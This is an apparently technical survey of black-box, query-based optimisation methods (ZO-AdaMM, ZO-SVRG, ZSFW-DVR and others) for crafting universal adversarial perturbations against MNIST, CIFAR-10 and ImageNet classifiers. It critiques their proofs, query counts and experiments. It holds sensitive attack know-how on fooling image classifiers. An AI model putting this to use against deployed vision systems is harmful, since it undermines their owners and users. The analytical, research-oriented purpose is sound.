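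Dividing by √v̂ barely distinguishes between pixels. With 55 directions on CIFAR-10, the squared noise in an average entry of g is about 56 times the square of its true value. The squares averaged in v are therefore almost entirely noise, which is similar for every pixel. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes R-AdaZO, a one-line change that averages h² instead of g². Since h has 19 times less noise variance, the true gradient would make up about a quarter of the new average, up from about 2%, if the gradient changes slowly. Qiu and colleagues' 2025 MNIST test used R-AdaZO as its newer update rule and still included ZO-AdaMM as a baseline.

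### Where plain projection gets stuck

Line 6 measures distance with the weights √v̂ (a Mahalanobis distance) instead of Euclidean distance. Chen and colleagues justify this with a counterexample. They minimise −2x₁ − x₂ subject to |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1, starting at (0.5, 0.5), with exact gradients and with β₁ and β₂ close to zero, so that ZO-AdaMM takes sign steps. The gradient is (−2, −1), so a step leads to (0.5 + α, 0.5 + α). The nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance is (0.5, 0.5) again, so the search never moves, whatever α is. But (0.6, 0.4) is also allowed and has a lower loss, −1.6 instead of −1.5.

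The constraint is described as a limit on the ℓ1 norm, but the set is actually an infinite strip, on which the loss has no minimum. The argument still holds with a true ℓ1 limit, |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, because the search gets stuck at the same point, while the minimum is at (1, 0).

The same thing happens on an ℓ2 ball. With r = 1 and the same loss, a sign step of 0.1 from (0.707, 0.707) leads to (0.807, 0.807), and rescaling returns the point to where it started. The loss there is −2.12, while the best point in the ball, (0.894, 0.447), has a loss of −2.24. With weights (2, 1), the sizes of the gradient's entries, line 6 takes (0.807, 0.807) to (0.736, 0.677). This moves the search along the circle towards the best point, where it then stays. The weighted projection has no closed formula for an ℓ2 ball, but the solution has the form wⱼ = √v̂ⱼ·w′ⱼ/(√v̂ⱼ + c), and the attacker can find the single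 number c by trial without any queries.

The counterexample applies less to noisy attacks, because its proof assumes an exact gradient estimate. When the noise in a gradient entry is much larger than the entry, the estimate has the right sign only slightly more than half the time, and the excess over half is roughly proportional to the entry's true size. Over many small steps, the signs therefore average to roughly the true gradient's direction, and the bias that gets the exact version stuck mostly disappears.

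Scaled projection doesn't solve the noise problem either. For constrained non-convex losses, Chen and colleagues prove that ZO-AdaMM converges only to a neighbourhood of a solution, and that the size of this neighbourhood depends on the variance of the gradient estimates. Their proof also sets β₁ to zero, which removes the momentum, whereas their experiments use 0.9.

### The 2019 universal attack

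Chen and colleagues tested ZO-AdaMM on Inception V3, looking for one perturbation shared by 100 randomly selected ImageNet images. They compared it over 40,000 iterations with ZO-NES, ZO-PSGD (projected gradient descent with estimated gradients) and ZO-SMD (mirror descent, which generalises projected gradient descent to other measures of distance). Each iteration used one image and ten random directions. If all ten directions share the query at the current point, each iteration takes 11 queries, for a total of 440,000. The paper reports squared norms. The table also gives the norms and the root-mean-square change per pixel value for an image with 268,203 values.

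| Method | ASR | Squared ℓ2 norm | ℓ2 norm | Change per pixel value, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-NES | 74% | 67.74 | 8.23 | 4.1 |
| ZO-PSGD | 78% | 49.92 | 7.07 | 3.5 |
| ZO-SMD | 79% | 47.36 | 6.88 | 3.4 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 84% | 38.40 | 6.20 | 3.1 |

The squared norms exaggerate the differences in size. ZO-AdaMM's perturbation is 43% smaller than ZO-NES's by squared norm but 25% smaller by norm. The success rates are for the images the attacker used to craft the perturbations, and the gap between ZO-AdaMM and ZO-SMD is five images.

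None of these methods had a fixed ℓ2 budget, because the objective was the penalty form. The only hard constraint was the valid pixel range, which sets a separate upper and lower limit for each entry of δ. The Euclidean and weighted projections therefore both clip each entry to its limits and give identical results. Chen and colleagues suggest that ZO-NES may do badly because of the convergence problem in their counterexample, but this can't be the reason in this test. A more likely cause is the sign step with only one image per iteration.

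The comparison also depends on how Chen and colleagues chose the learning rates. For each competing method, they tried several rates and kept the one with the lowest final objective among successful attacks. The lists they give are for the smaller attack on the ten bramblings, where halving ZO-SMD's rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 cut its final objective from 61 to 30. That factor of two is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table, so a slightly worse search for learning rates could have changed the ranking of the three weaker methods.

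ZO-AdaMM had more settings to tune. Chen and colleagues ran a grid of 25 combinations of β₁ and β₂ for 1,000 iterations each, or about 275,000 queries for one problem, more than half as many as the main attack used. The table therefore compares well-tuned methods and doesn't show which would do best for an attacker limited to one run. ZO-AdaMM's lead over ZO-NES is still fairly convincing, because it fools ten more images with a much smaller perturbation.

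### ZO-HGD

A year later, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Hybrid Gradient Descent*, kept the simplest update rule, w ← w − αg, and changed the gradient estimate. ZO-HGD mixes two estimates at each iteration:

1. Estimate the gradient from 50 random directions.
2. Use the size of each entry in this estimate to decide which pixel values are worth measuring separately. Larger entries get a higher probability, and the probabilities add up to 50.
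3. Draw pixel values with these probabilities, measure the slope along each, and divide it by its probability so that the average stays correct.
4. Step along a weighted average of the two estimates.

For example, if four entries have sizes 6, 2, 1 and 1 and the attacker can make two measurements on average, it measures them with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

The selection in line 2 can help only if the first estimate shows which pixels matter. With 50 directions for 3,072 pixel values, each entry of the estimate is mostly noise, so the choice is close to random. If the attacker chose pixel values with equal probability, the convergence rate that Sharma and colleagues prove would be the same as for 100 random directions, so mixing alone brings no theoretical gain. Their formula for the best mixing weight gives about one half in that case. In the experiment, they instead shifted the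 weight steadily from the pixel measurements to the random directions over the run.

Sharma and colleagues tested ZO-HGD on a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, running 50 trials with ten random test images each. They compared it with ZO-SGD, ZO-signSGD and ZO-SCD, which measures slopes along randomly chosen pixel values. All methods used the penalty form with λ = 10 and ran for 1,000 iterations, with 100 directions or pixel values per iteration. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method. ZO-HGD had a clearly higher success rate than the others, most visibly between 25,000 and 50,000 queries, but the paper shows the rates only as box plots.

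These query counts need converting to single-image queries before they are compared with those of other attacks. Sharma and colleagues count 100 queries per iteration, but each slope needs two loss values, and each loss value needs ten queries if it covers all ten images. The number of single-image queries could therefore be up to 20 times higher. The researchers also list the number of queries before the first success on five images from one trial, and ZO-HGD's numbers are 10% to 24% lower than ZO-SGD's. Some are below 40, fewer than one iteration uses, so these are probably iteration counts.

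In that trial, the final ℓ2 norms were 0.67 for ZO-SGD, 0.69 for ZO-signSGD, 0.71 for ZO-SCD and 0.77 for ZO-HGD. Sharma and colleagues call these sizes comparable, but ZO-HGD, the most successful method, also made the largest perturbation, 15% larger than ZO-SGD's. Some of its advantage may therefore come from size rather than better gradient estimates. Rescaling w to a common ℓ2 norm after every step would have shown whether it does, without extra queries.

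## Variance reduction and the ten-image MNIST test

The momentum in ZO-AdaMM lowers noise by averaging gradient estimates from earlier points, but those estimates go out of date as the search moves. Variance reduction also reuses earlier estimates, but corrects them for the change in position. The best-known variance reduction method, SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient), uses exact gradients. In 2018 Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues adapted it to estimated gradients as ZO-SVRG and tested it on ten MNIST images of the digit 1, a test that later papers copied or varied.

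### A snapshot and cheap corrections

Let ĝ_B(w) be the gradient estimate at w from a mini-batch B of m images. The attacker repeats four steps:

1. Take a snapshot w̃ of the current vector and estimate the gradient there from all n crafting images. Call this estimate G.
2. At each of the next few updates, draw a mini-batch and estimate its gradient at both w and w̃.
3. Step against v = ĝ_B(w) − ĝ_B(w̃) + G.
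4. After a fixed number of updates, take a new snapshot.

The difference ĝ_B(w) − ĝ_B(w̃) measures how much the batch's gradient has changed since the snapshot, and adding G turns that change into an estimate for the whole crafting set. For example, take one pixel, three images and exact slopes, with one image per batch:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the snapshot | 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
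| Slope at the current point | 5.2 | −0.9 | −1.3 | 1 |
| Corrected slope | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1 |

An attacker who samples one image without the correction gets the wrong sign two times in three, whereas the corrected slope is close to the average for every image. The remaining error depends on how differently the images' slopes have changed since the snapshot, so the attacker has to renew the snapshot before w has moved far.

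### Why estimated gradients stay noisy

The correction works because the image noise in ĝ_B(w) also appears in ĝ_B(w̃) and cancels. Noise from random directions cancels only if both estimates use the same directions. ZO-SVRG uses one set of directions at the snapshot and a fresh set at the current point, as Ji, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improved Zeroth-Order Variance Reduced Algorithms and Analysis for Nonconvex Optimization*.

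This matters even in the first update after a snapshot, when w and w̃ are the same point and an ideal correction would remove all the image noise. With q shared unit-sphere directions and a small μ, the expected squared errors at that moment are

- plain estimate: ((d − 1)/q) (‖∇L‖² + σ²/m) + σ²/m
- ZO-SVRG estimate: ((d − 1)/q) (‖∇L‖² + 2σ²/m)

The correction removes the image noise σ²/m at the end of the first line, but it adds direction noise that is (d − 1)/q times as large. The correction therefore lowers the total noise only if q is at least about d, which is 784 for MNIST. With q = 30 directions, the ZO-SVRG estimate is noisier than the plain estimate.

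The convergence bounds of Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues have the same problem. They limit the expected squared length of the gradient when the search ends after T updates and S snapshots. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes that q is at most d.

| Method | Directions per image | Bound on the squared gradient | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD (no snapshots) | 1 | √(d/T) | mT |
| ZO-SVRG | 1 | d/T + 1/m | nS + mT |
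| ZO-SVRG-Ave | q | d/T + 1/(mq) | q(nS + mT) |
| ZO-SVRG-Coord | all d coordinates | d/T | d(nS + mT) |

As the search runs longer, d/T falls faster than √(d/T), but 1/m stays constant. With d = 784, m = 5 and 10,000 updates, both ZO-SGD and ZO-SVRG have a bound of about 0.28. After a million updates, ZO-SGD's bound is 0.03 and ZO-SVRG's is still 0.2. Constants could change these figures, but ZO-SGD would still have the lower bound in the long run. The 1/m term disappears if every batch contains all n images, but then the snapshot terms cancel and the method is ordinary gradient descent on the full crafting set.

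### The 2018 experiment

Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. They chose ten images of the digit 1 that the network classified correctly and searched for one arctanh vector w for all ten. Their loss for each image was the hinged margin in log-probabilities, with κ = 0, plus the squared length of the pixel change. Both ZO-SGD and ZO-SVRG-Ave used batches of five images and a constant step size of 30/784, and ZO-SVRG-Ave took a new snapshot after every ten updates.

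| Method | Queries to reach a loss of 7, relative to ZO-SGD | Reported distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD | 1 | 5.22 |
| ZO-SVRG-Ave, q = 10 | about 30 | 4.91 (6% lower) |
| ZO-SVRG-Ave, q = 20 | about 77 | 3.91 (25% lower) |
| ZO-SVRG-Ave, q = 30 | about 380 | 3.67 (30% lower) |

So variance reduction produced smaller perturbations but used far more queries to reach the same loss. The extra queries per update explain only part of the difference. With forward differences, ten updates of ZO-SGD take 100 queries. Ten updates of ZO-SVRG-Ave, including the snapshot, take at most 1,210 for q = 10 and 3,410 for q = 30, which is 12 and 34 times as many. The reported ratios are 30 and 380, so ZO-SVRG-Ave must also have needed more updates to reach a loss of 7. But Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues report that it converged to a more accurate solution, and that its path was steadier when it used more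 directions.

The distortion figures are probably squared lengths, though they are labelled ℓ2 distortion in the table. Once an image is fooled, its loss is the squared pixel change. If ZO-SGD's 5.22 were a length, each fooled image would add about 27 to the total loss, and at an average loss of 7 at most two of the ten images could be fooled. If the figures are squares, the lengths are 2.3 for ZO-SGD and 1.9 for ZO-SVRG-Ave with q = 30, so the ZO-SVRG-Ave perturbation is 16% shorter rather than 30%.

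The experiment also doesn't show that the snapshots caused the improvement, because ZO-SVRG-Ave averaged over 10 to 30 directions and ZO-SGD used only one. By the error formulas above, only the extra directions helped. A run of ZO-SGD with 30 directions would have shown whether the snapshots made a difference.

The comparison also did not let ZO-SGD use extra queries effectively. At a constant step size, noise in its gradient estimates eventually stops it from getting closer to the minimum. An attacker with 380 times as many queries could take more, smaller steps, which would also lower the final loss.

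Another experiment in the same paper does compare methods with the same number of queries, 7.3 million each. The task was to predict from 145 chemical features whether a material conducts electricity. ZO-SVRG with one direction and batches of 40 had the lowest test error, 11.2%, followed by ZO-SGD with 12.6%, ZO-SVRG-Ave with 15.3% and ZO-SVRG-Coord with 20.7%. Methods with more accurate gradient estimates used more queries per update, so they made fewer updates. ZO-SGD made 730,000 and ZO-SVRG-Coord made 2,500.

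### Using the same directions twice

Direction noise does cancel if the attacker queries along the same direction at both points. SZVR-G, the 2018 algorithm of Liu, Cheng and colleagues, does this by reusing stored directions. At the snapshot w̃, the attacker draws a set of Gaussian directions, saves their random seeds, and averages the slopes over these directions and a sample of images. For each later update, the attacker picks one image and one stored direction and compares the slopes at w and w̃. The correction shrinks to zero as w approaches w̃, so both image noise and direction noise fall. The error in the snapshot estimate remains until the next snapshot.

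For a single loss function, Liu, Cheng and colleagues derive a query count proportional to d^(2/3), where earlier methods needed one proportional to d. On CIFAR-10 that would cut the number of queries by a factor of about 15, but the result can't hold in general. Suppose the loss is ½‖w − a‖², where a has length 1, and the search starts at w = 0. Every update is a combination of the random directions drawn so far, so after k directions the search is still inside a random k-dimensional subspace, which on average contains only k/d of the squared length of a. To halve the gradient, the attacker needs k to be about three quarters of d, and d^(2/3) directions are far too few when d is large. The likely error is that the proof averages over the stored directions as if they were independent of the current point, which depends on them through earlier updates.

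In the experiments, SZVR-G still did better than two methods without variance reduction. On logistic regression with 100 MNIST images, every query covered all the images, so the only noise came from the random directions, and SZVR-G reached a lower loss for the same number of queries. The universal attack targeted networks with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 82.5% on CIFAR-10. Liu, Cheng and colleagues plot the objective and the length of its gradient against the number of queries, and SZVR-G is lower on both measures for each dataset. The main text gives neither a success rate nor the number of images, so it is hard to tell from these curves how many images a perturbation of a given size would fool.

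Ji and colleagues fixed ZO-SVRG with a different combination of gradient estimates. Their ZO-SVRG-Coord-Rand estimates the snapshot gradient along all d coordinates, which removes its direction noise. For each image in a later batch, it draws one fresh random direction and uses it at both w and w̃. They prove that the expected squared length of the difference between these two estimates is at most about 3d times the squared change in the image's gradient since the snapshot, plus a small term for μ. This bound does not depend on the length of the gradient, so the 1/m error disappears.

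They also gave a new analysis of ZO-SVRG-Coord. It allows a step size that doesn't shrink with d, whereas the 2018 analysis required steps proportional to 1/d. A third algorithm, ZO-SPIDER-Coord, compares each point with the previous one instead of a fixed snapshot:

v_new = ĝ_B(w_new) − ĝ_B(w_old) + v_old.

The two points are always close, so each correction is small, but the errors add up until the attacker measures a full gradient again.

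The next table gives, up to constant factors, how many queries each method needs to bring the expected squared gradient down to ε. The last two columns compare the methods with full-batch gradient descent for ten images and for the 45,628 CIFAR-10 images that Ye and colleagues attack.

| Method | Queries | Saving with n = 10 | Saving with n = 45,628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | dn/ε | 1 | 1 |
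| ZO-SVRG-Coord and ZO-SVRG-Coord-Rand | dn^(2/3)/ε | 2.2 times | 36 times |
| ZO-SPIDER-Coord | dn^(1/2)/ε | 3.2 times | 214 times |

According to Ji and colleagues, every earlier SVRG-type method needed more queries in theory than either full-batch gradient descent or ZO-SGD. The large ratios in the 2018 experiment are consistent with that.

Their own attack used the same kind of MNIST network and the same loss, on images of the digits 1 and 4. They weighted the squared pixel change by 1 for the digit 1 and by 0.1 for the digit 4, so the same change added less to the loss on the 4s. In the results, again plotted as curves, all three of their recommended methods reached a lower loss than ZO-SGD and ZO-SVRG-Ave, both per update and per query. ZO-SVRG-Coord-Rand did best, and on the 4s it also had the lowest distortion. ZO-SPIDER-Coord has a better theoretical query count than the SVRG-type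 methods but did no better in practice.

Coordinate estimates therefore look good in this test, although they did badly in the 2018 chemistry experiment. The main difference is the step size. An accurate estimate is worth its queries only if the attacker takes a long step with it, and the 1/d rule prevented long steps in the chemistry experiment.

### Spreading the search over several machines

*Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Stochastic Distributed Nonconvex Optimization* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the search among N machines. Each machine has its own copy of the search vector and its own part of the loss, so none needs access to all the data. At each update, a machine queries its part of the loss at two points, takes a step, and exchanges its vector with neighbouring machines, which pulls the copies together.

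After T updates on N machines, the bound is √(d/(NT)), so four machines need a quarter as many updates as one to reach a given accuracy. The total number of queries stays on the order of d/ε², the same as for ZO-SGD on one machine. The extra machines save time, but a classifier's owner who counts all incoming queries would see no reduction. Yi and colleagues compared their algorithms with centralised and distributed methods by generating adversarial examples against a neural network.

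### Orthogonal directions and ten million queries

In 2025, *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* introduced VR-SZD. It computes its snapshot gradient with forward differences along all coordinates. Each update then estimates the gradient of every image in a batch of m along q perpendicular directions, using the same directions at the current point and the snapshot, which takes 2m(q + 1) queries. The theoretical query count, dn^(2/3)/ε, is no better than that of Ji and colleagues, but VR-SZD is intended to do better in practice. Its estimates are meant to be more accurate than those from one random direction, which allows longer steps, and to avoid the 2d queries per image that a coordinate estimate needs.

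The attack searched for one perturbation for each of the digits 1, 4 and 9, using up to ten million queries per run. The target was an MNIST network with 98.7% test accuracy, trained with defensive distillation to make it harder to attack. The objective added half the squared length of δ to the hinged margin with κ = 1. Over ten runs per digit, VR-SZD lowered both the objective and the network's accuracy on the attacked images faster than three kinds of competitor, two with variance reduction and one without.

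The size of its lead calls for caution because the starting point was far from neutral. The team drew every entry of δ between −0.5 and −0.3. They call this a small perturbation because −0.5 stands for a black pixel in an image, but in a perturbation −0.5 shifts a pixel by half its range. The starting δ has a length of about 11, more than any MNIST budget in this report, and its size penalty alone is about 64. Much of the early fall in the objective may be this penalty shrinking, which can happen without querying the classifier. The accuracy curves are better evidence because they don't include the penalty.

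The tuning also took far more queries than the attack. The team tried every combination of the listed settings with five full runs each. VR-SZD had 192 combinations, so tuning for one digit took 9.6 billion queries, 960 times the budget of the attack. The variance-reduced competitors had 48 combinations each, because they have no setting for the number of directions. The team states that the budgets exclude the tuning queries.

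### Changing only a few pixel values

Yuan and colleagues applied variance reduction under a different constraint. Their universal perturbation can change at most 60 of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, with no limit on its ℓ2 length. After each update, the algorithm keeps the 60 largest entries of the perturbation and sets the rest to zero, a step called hard thresholding. Noisy gradients are especially harmful here because an entry that is large only by chance can take the place of a useful one.

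The ℓ2 length can still be large. Changing each of sixty values by the full range gives a length of √60 ≈ 7.7, about three times the 2.5 that Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 budget allows. The results therefore can't be compared with those of ℓ2 attacks.

The test set followed the 2018 model, with ten images from the class "airplane". Each run stopped after about 600 loss evaluations, each on a single image. Estimating one gradient from all ten images with ten directions takes 110 evaluations, so a method that uses the full set gets only about five updates. SARAH-SZHT, which uses variance reduction and compares successive points as ZO-SPIDER-Coord does, fooled the most images. Yuan and colleagues report seven of ten, but the labels in their table show six. By the same labels, SZOHT, which has no variance reduction, fooled five, and the other two variance-reduced methods fooled four each. One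 of those two had the lowest final loss. This test is therefore weak evidence that variance reduction raises the success rate, because a single image could change the ranking.

### What ten images of one class can show

A test on ten images suits a comparison of optimisation methods. The runs are short enough to repeat many times, and because every method minimises the same function, one that reaches a lower loss with fewer queries is better on that function. But the small set favours some methods over others, so their ranking may differ on a larger set.

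Variance reduction was invented to reduce the noise from sampling images, and with ten images there is hardly any. At q = 30 on MNIST, the direction noise is at least 26 times the image noise. The theoretical saving over full-batch gradient descent is also smallest for small n, as the table above shows, so the test may understate the benefit of SVRG-type methods.

The ten-image test also makes coordinate snapshots look practical. A central-difference pass over ten MNIST images takes 15,680 queries, while one over the 1,131 images of the digit 1 in Ye and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe experiments takes 1.8 million. A budget of ten million queries therefore allows more than 600 snapshots in the first case but only five in the second.

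The test provides much less evidence about universality. Ten handwritten 1s are nearly the same picture, a single stroke at slightly different angles, and a change that turns one into a 7 will probably work on several others. A shared perturbation for ten such images is closer to an attack on one image than to the 2017 perturbations, which fooled networks on photographs from a thousand classes. The test also measures success counts and distortions only on the ten images used to craft the perturbation, so it doesn't show how well the perturbation works on other images.

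Researchers could check this with very little extra computation. Testing a finished perturbation on the other 1,121 images of the digit 1 takes one query per image, about as many in total as ten updates of ZO-SVRG-Ave with q = 10. Repeating the test on the other nine digits would show whether the perturbation exploits a weakness that the classes share or only one specific to how the network recognizes a 1.

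## Variance-reduced Frank–Wolfe on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ye and colleagues tested zeroth-order stochastic Frank–Wolfe with double variance reduction (ZSFW-DVR), which reduces both image noise and direction noise. They used 1,131 MNIST images and 45,628 CIFAR-10 images, many more than in the ten-image test. They searched for one arctanh vector w of length at most r and plotted the ASR against the number of queries.

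### Earlier Frank–Wolfe methods without gradients

Noise in the gradient estimate sends a Frank–Wolfe step towards the wrong point on the edge of the ball. In *Towards Gradient Free and Projection Free Stochastic Optimization*, Sahu, Zaheer and Kar (2018) warn that the search can diverge if this noise doesn't fade. They use as few as one random direction per step and choose the step from a running average of the estimates, giving each new estimate less weight as the search goes on. They also describe a deterministic version that measures the slope along every coordinate.

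Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018), in *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, reduce the noise by using many more directions. The number their method needs per step grows in proportion to dT, where T is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, that is about three million directions per step, the same number as in a thousand full coordinate passes.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, applied Frank–Wolfe with momentum to single images, mostly under an ℓ∞ constraint. They prefer it to projection because projected attacks tend to end on or near the edge of the allowed set, which makes the perturbation larger than necessary. This advantage doesn't affect the results of a test with a fixed budget, because any perturbation within the budget is treated the same regardless of size.

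Huang, Tao and Chen (2020), in *Accelerated Stochastic Gradient-free and Projection-free Methods*, introduced Acc-SZOFW, which combines momentum with a correction like the one in ZO-SPIDER-Coord. At regular intervals it estimates the gradient on all images, and in between it adds the change since the previous point, estimated from a mini-batch. They tested it on universal attacks with an ℓ∞ cap of 0.3 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 this cap allows every pixel value to change by 76 grey levels, so the test provides little evidence about small perturbations. Coordinate estimates of the gradient needed so many queries that the versions using random directions lowered the loss faster per query.

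### The algorithm

ZSFW-DVR keeps one running estimate g of the gradient and updates it after every move:

1. Start with a plain estimate g from q random Gaussian directions, averaged over all n images.
2. Take a Frank–Wolfe step of size γ towards s, the point on the edge of the ball opposite g.
3. Draw q new directions. With probability p, refresh g using all n images. Otherwise, update g using only m randomly chosen images.
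4. Go back to step 2.

The random choice in step 3 comes from PAGE, a 2021 method that computes the full gradient exactly at each refresh. Ye and colleagues replace the full gradient with a correction along the sampled directions. For each direction uⱼ, the attacker measures the slope hⱼ of the average loss and compares it with uⱼ·g, the slope that the running estimate predicts:

g ← g + (1/(d + q + 1)) Σⱼ (hⱼ − uⱼ·g) uⱼ.

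In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true gradient is (2, 4). Suppose g is (1, 1). With one direction, the divisor is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Along u = (1, 1), the measured slope is 6 and the predicted slope is 2, so the attacker adds (6 − 2)/4 = 1 to each entry of g and gets (2, 2). The squared error falls from 10 to 4. Measuring along (1, −1) instead would give (0.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 8.5. A plain estimate from either direction has a squared error of 20.

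The update in the other case is

g ← g + ĝ_B(w_new) − ĝ_B(w_old),

with the same images and the same directions at both points. Unlike the ZO-SVRG correction, it therefore shrinks to zero as the two points approach each other.

### Noise at the edge of the budget

Suppose the loss is ½‖w − a‖² for a point a at distance 10 from the origin. Without a constraint, the search ends at w = a, where the gradient and the slope in every direction are zero, so even one random direction estimates the gradient exactly. With a limit of r = 5, the best w lies halfway to a, and the gradient there has length 5. A plain estimate from 55 directions on CIFAR-10 then has an error of about 37. An attacker who had found the best w would step away from it on the next iteration, because s, the point the step moves toward, almost certainly lies in another direction.

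The refresh avoids this because its noise depends on the error in g, not on the length of the gradient. If g is already correct, every measured slope matches its prediction and g stays the same. For small μ, each refresh multiplies the expected squared error by 1 − q/(d + q + 1). Choosing d + q + 1 as the divisor minimizes this factor.

With q = 55 on CIFAR-10, each refresh removes only 1.8% of the squared error. Fifty-six refreshes use about as many queries as one central-difference pass along all coordinates. If w stayed fixed, they would leave 37% of the squared error, while the full pass would leave almost none. Refreshes are useful because they spread the measurement over time, which lets the attacker keep moving w.

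Each mini-batch update adds new error. On CIFAR-10, with 70 images and 55 directions, this is at most about 57 times the squared change in the gradient, if the smoothness constants for single images and for the average are equal. If refreshes come every 70 steps on average, the error in g settles at up to 475 times the change in the gradient over one step. For g to be more accurate than a plain estimate, the steps may therefore have to be short enough that the gradient changes by less than about 1.6% of its length per step.

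Step 1 of the algorithm looks like a mistake. The plain estimate from 55 directions has a squared error 56 times the squared length of the gradient, while the squared error of g = 0 equals that squared length. An attacker could instead start from zero and refresh once. The first step would have the same direction as with the plain estimate, but the noise kept in g would be much smaller. After 56 refreshes at a fixed w, g would be about 37 degrees from the true gradient, instead of about 78 degrees with the published start.

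### Query bounds

The table gives Ye and colleagues' comparison of the number of queries needed to reduce the Frank–Wolfe gap of a non-convex loss to ε, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Total queries | Average queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | d^(4/3)/ε⁴ | 1 |
| Balasubramanian and Ghadimi | d/ε⁴ | dT |
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues | dn/ε⁴ | dnT |
| Huang and colleagues | dn^(1/2)/ε² | dn^(1/2) |
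| Ye and colleagues | d^(3/2)n^(1/2)/ε² | d^(1/2)n^(1/2) |

The bound for ZSFW-DVR is worse than that of Huang and colleagues by a factor of √d, which is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10, but each step uses √d times fewer queries. This helps most when the query budget is small. With 100 million queries for the CIFAR-10 set, an attacker could make 20 refreshes with ZSFW-DVR but could not finish the first coordinate pass of Acc-SZOFW, which takes 280 million.

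The exponent 3/2 comes from choosing q = √d. For q up to d, the leading terms of the general bound are proportional to d²/q, so using more directions per step lowers the total. With q = d, both the dependence on d and the number of queries per step would match those of Huang and colleagues.

Let L̂ limit how fast the gradient of any single image's loss can change, and let L do the same for the average loss. The bound in the table also requires L to be at most L̂/n^(1/4), so L must be at least 5.8 times smaller than L̂ for 1,131 images and 14.6 times smaller for 45,628. Otherwise, Ye and colleagues' bound is dominated by a term of nd^(3/2)L²/ε². If L and L̂ are about equal, the total is worse than dn/ε², the bound Huang and colleagues prove for a deterministic method that measures every coordinate on every image at every step.

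Ye and colleagues show that L̂ can be almost n times L, using an example where each image's loss curves sharply along its own coordinate. But universal perturbations probably work because many images share curved directions, as the 2017 analysis concluded. Shared curvature doesn't average out, so the condition may well fail on problems where universal attacks succeed.

The comparison also leaves out *Can Stochastic Zeroth-Order Frank-Wolfe Method Converge Faster for Non-Convex Problems?*, in which Gao and Huang (2020) prove bounds of dn^(1/2)/ε² for one algorithm and dn^(1/2)/ε for another. Both are lower than the bound for ZSFW-DVR, though ε may not measure the same thing in every bound.

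For convex losses, Ye and colleagues prove a better bound, dn^(1/2)/ε, with a constant average number of queries per step. This result doesn't cover the attack, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex. A 2024 paper, *Double Variance Reduction*, had already removed both kinds of noise using only random directions, with a constant expected number of queries per step, for problems that add a second term to the loss.

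### Smoothness

All these guarantees for ZSFW-DVR assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Networks such as ResNet-18, the 18-layer residual network in the CIFAR-10 test, violate this assumption because they use the function max(t, 0) between layers, and its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. The margin loss also violates it because it has kinks.

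Chen, Zhou and colleagues admit that the smoothness assumption fails for deep networks in general, but defend it by citing a study of batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. That study concerns the loss as a function of the weights during training. After training, the layer only multiplies and shifts its inputs by fixed numbers, which can't remove a kink.

The proof could be applied to the smoothed loss instead, since finite differences estimate its gradient without bias, but the curvature would be very large. Smoothing max(t, 0) with a Gaussian of width μ leaves a curvature of about 0.4/μ at the kink. With r = 5, 100,000 steps and the recommended values of p and m, the theory's formula gives μ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ on CIFAR-10, so the curvature at a kink would be over 400 million.

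This μ is also too small to use in practice. If the gradient has length 1, the two loss values in a central difference differ by about two billionths, while neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are 60 billionths apart. An attacker has to choose a much larger μ, and Ye and colleagues don't report the value they used.

Other researchers have dropped the smoothness assumption. *Faster Gradient-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2023) treats per-image attacks on convolutional networks as a nonsmooth problem and tests its algorithms on the 10,000 test images each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Constrained Nonconvex Nonsmooth Stochastic Optimization*, extend the Frank–Wolfe gap to nonsmooth losses and prove convergence rates under a constraint. Their theory fits the universal attack better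 than the theory for ZSFW-DVR, but it covers different algorithms.

### The experiment

Ye and colleagues attacked only images that the networks classified correctly.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,131, all of the digit 1 | 45,628 from all ten classes |
| Accuracy of the network | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| Limit r on the length of w | 10 | 5 |
| Images per mini-batch, m | 33 | 70 |
| Directions, q | 28 | 55 |
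| Queries per refresh, 2nq | 63,336 | 5,019,080 |
| Queries per mini-batch update, 4mq | 3,696 | 15,400 |

The numbers of directions match the theory, since √784 = 28 and √3,072 ≈ 55. The MNIST batch size also matches, since √1,131 ≈ 34, but the theoretical batch size for CIFAR-10 is about 214. The paper doesn't state the refresh probability p used in the attacks.

The three competing methods were ZOFWGD, the deterministic algorithm of Sahu and colleagues; ZOFWSGD, their stochastic algorithm; and AccSZOFW, the method of Huang and colleagues with coordinate estimates. The methods differ greatly in how many steps they can take. The next table gives estimates for CIFAR-10, assuming that ZSFW-DVR refreshes as often as AccSZOFW (once every 70 steps) and that ZOFWGD and ZOFWSGD use forward differences.

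| Method | Average queries per step | Steps in ten billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOFWGD | 140 million | 71 |
| AccSZOFW | 4.9 million | 2,100 |
| ZSFW-DVR | 87,000 | 115,000 |
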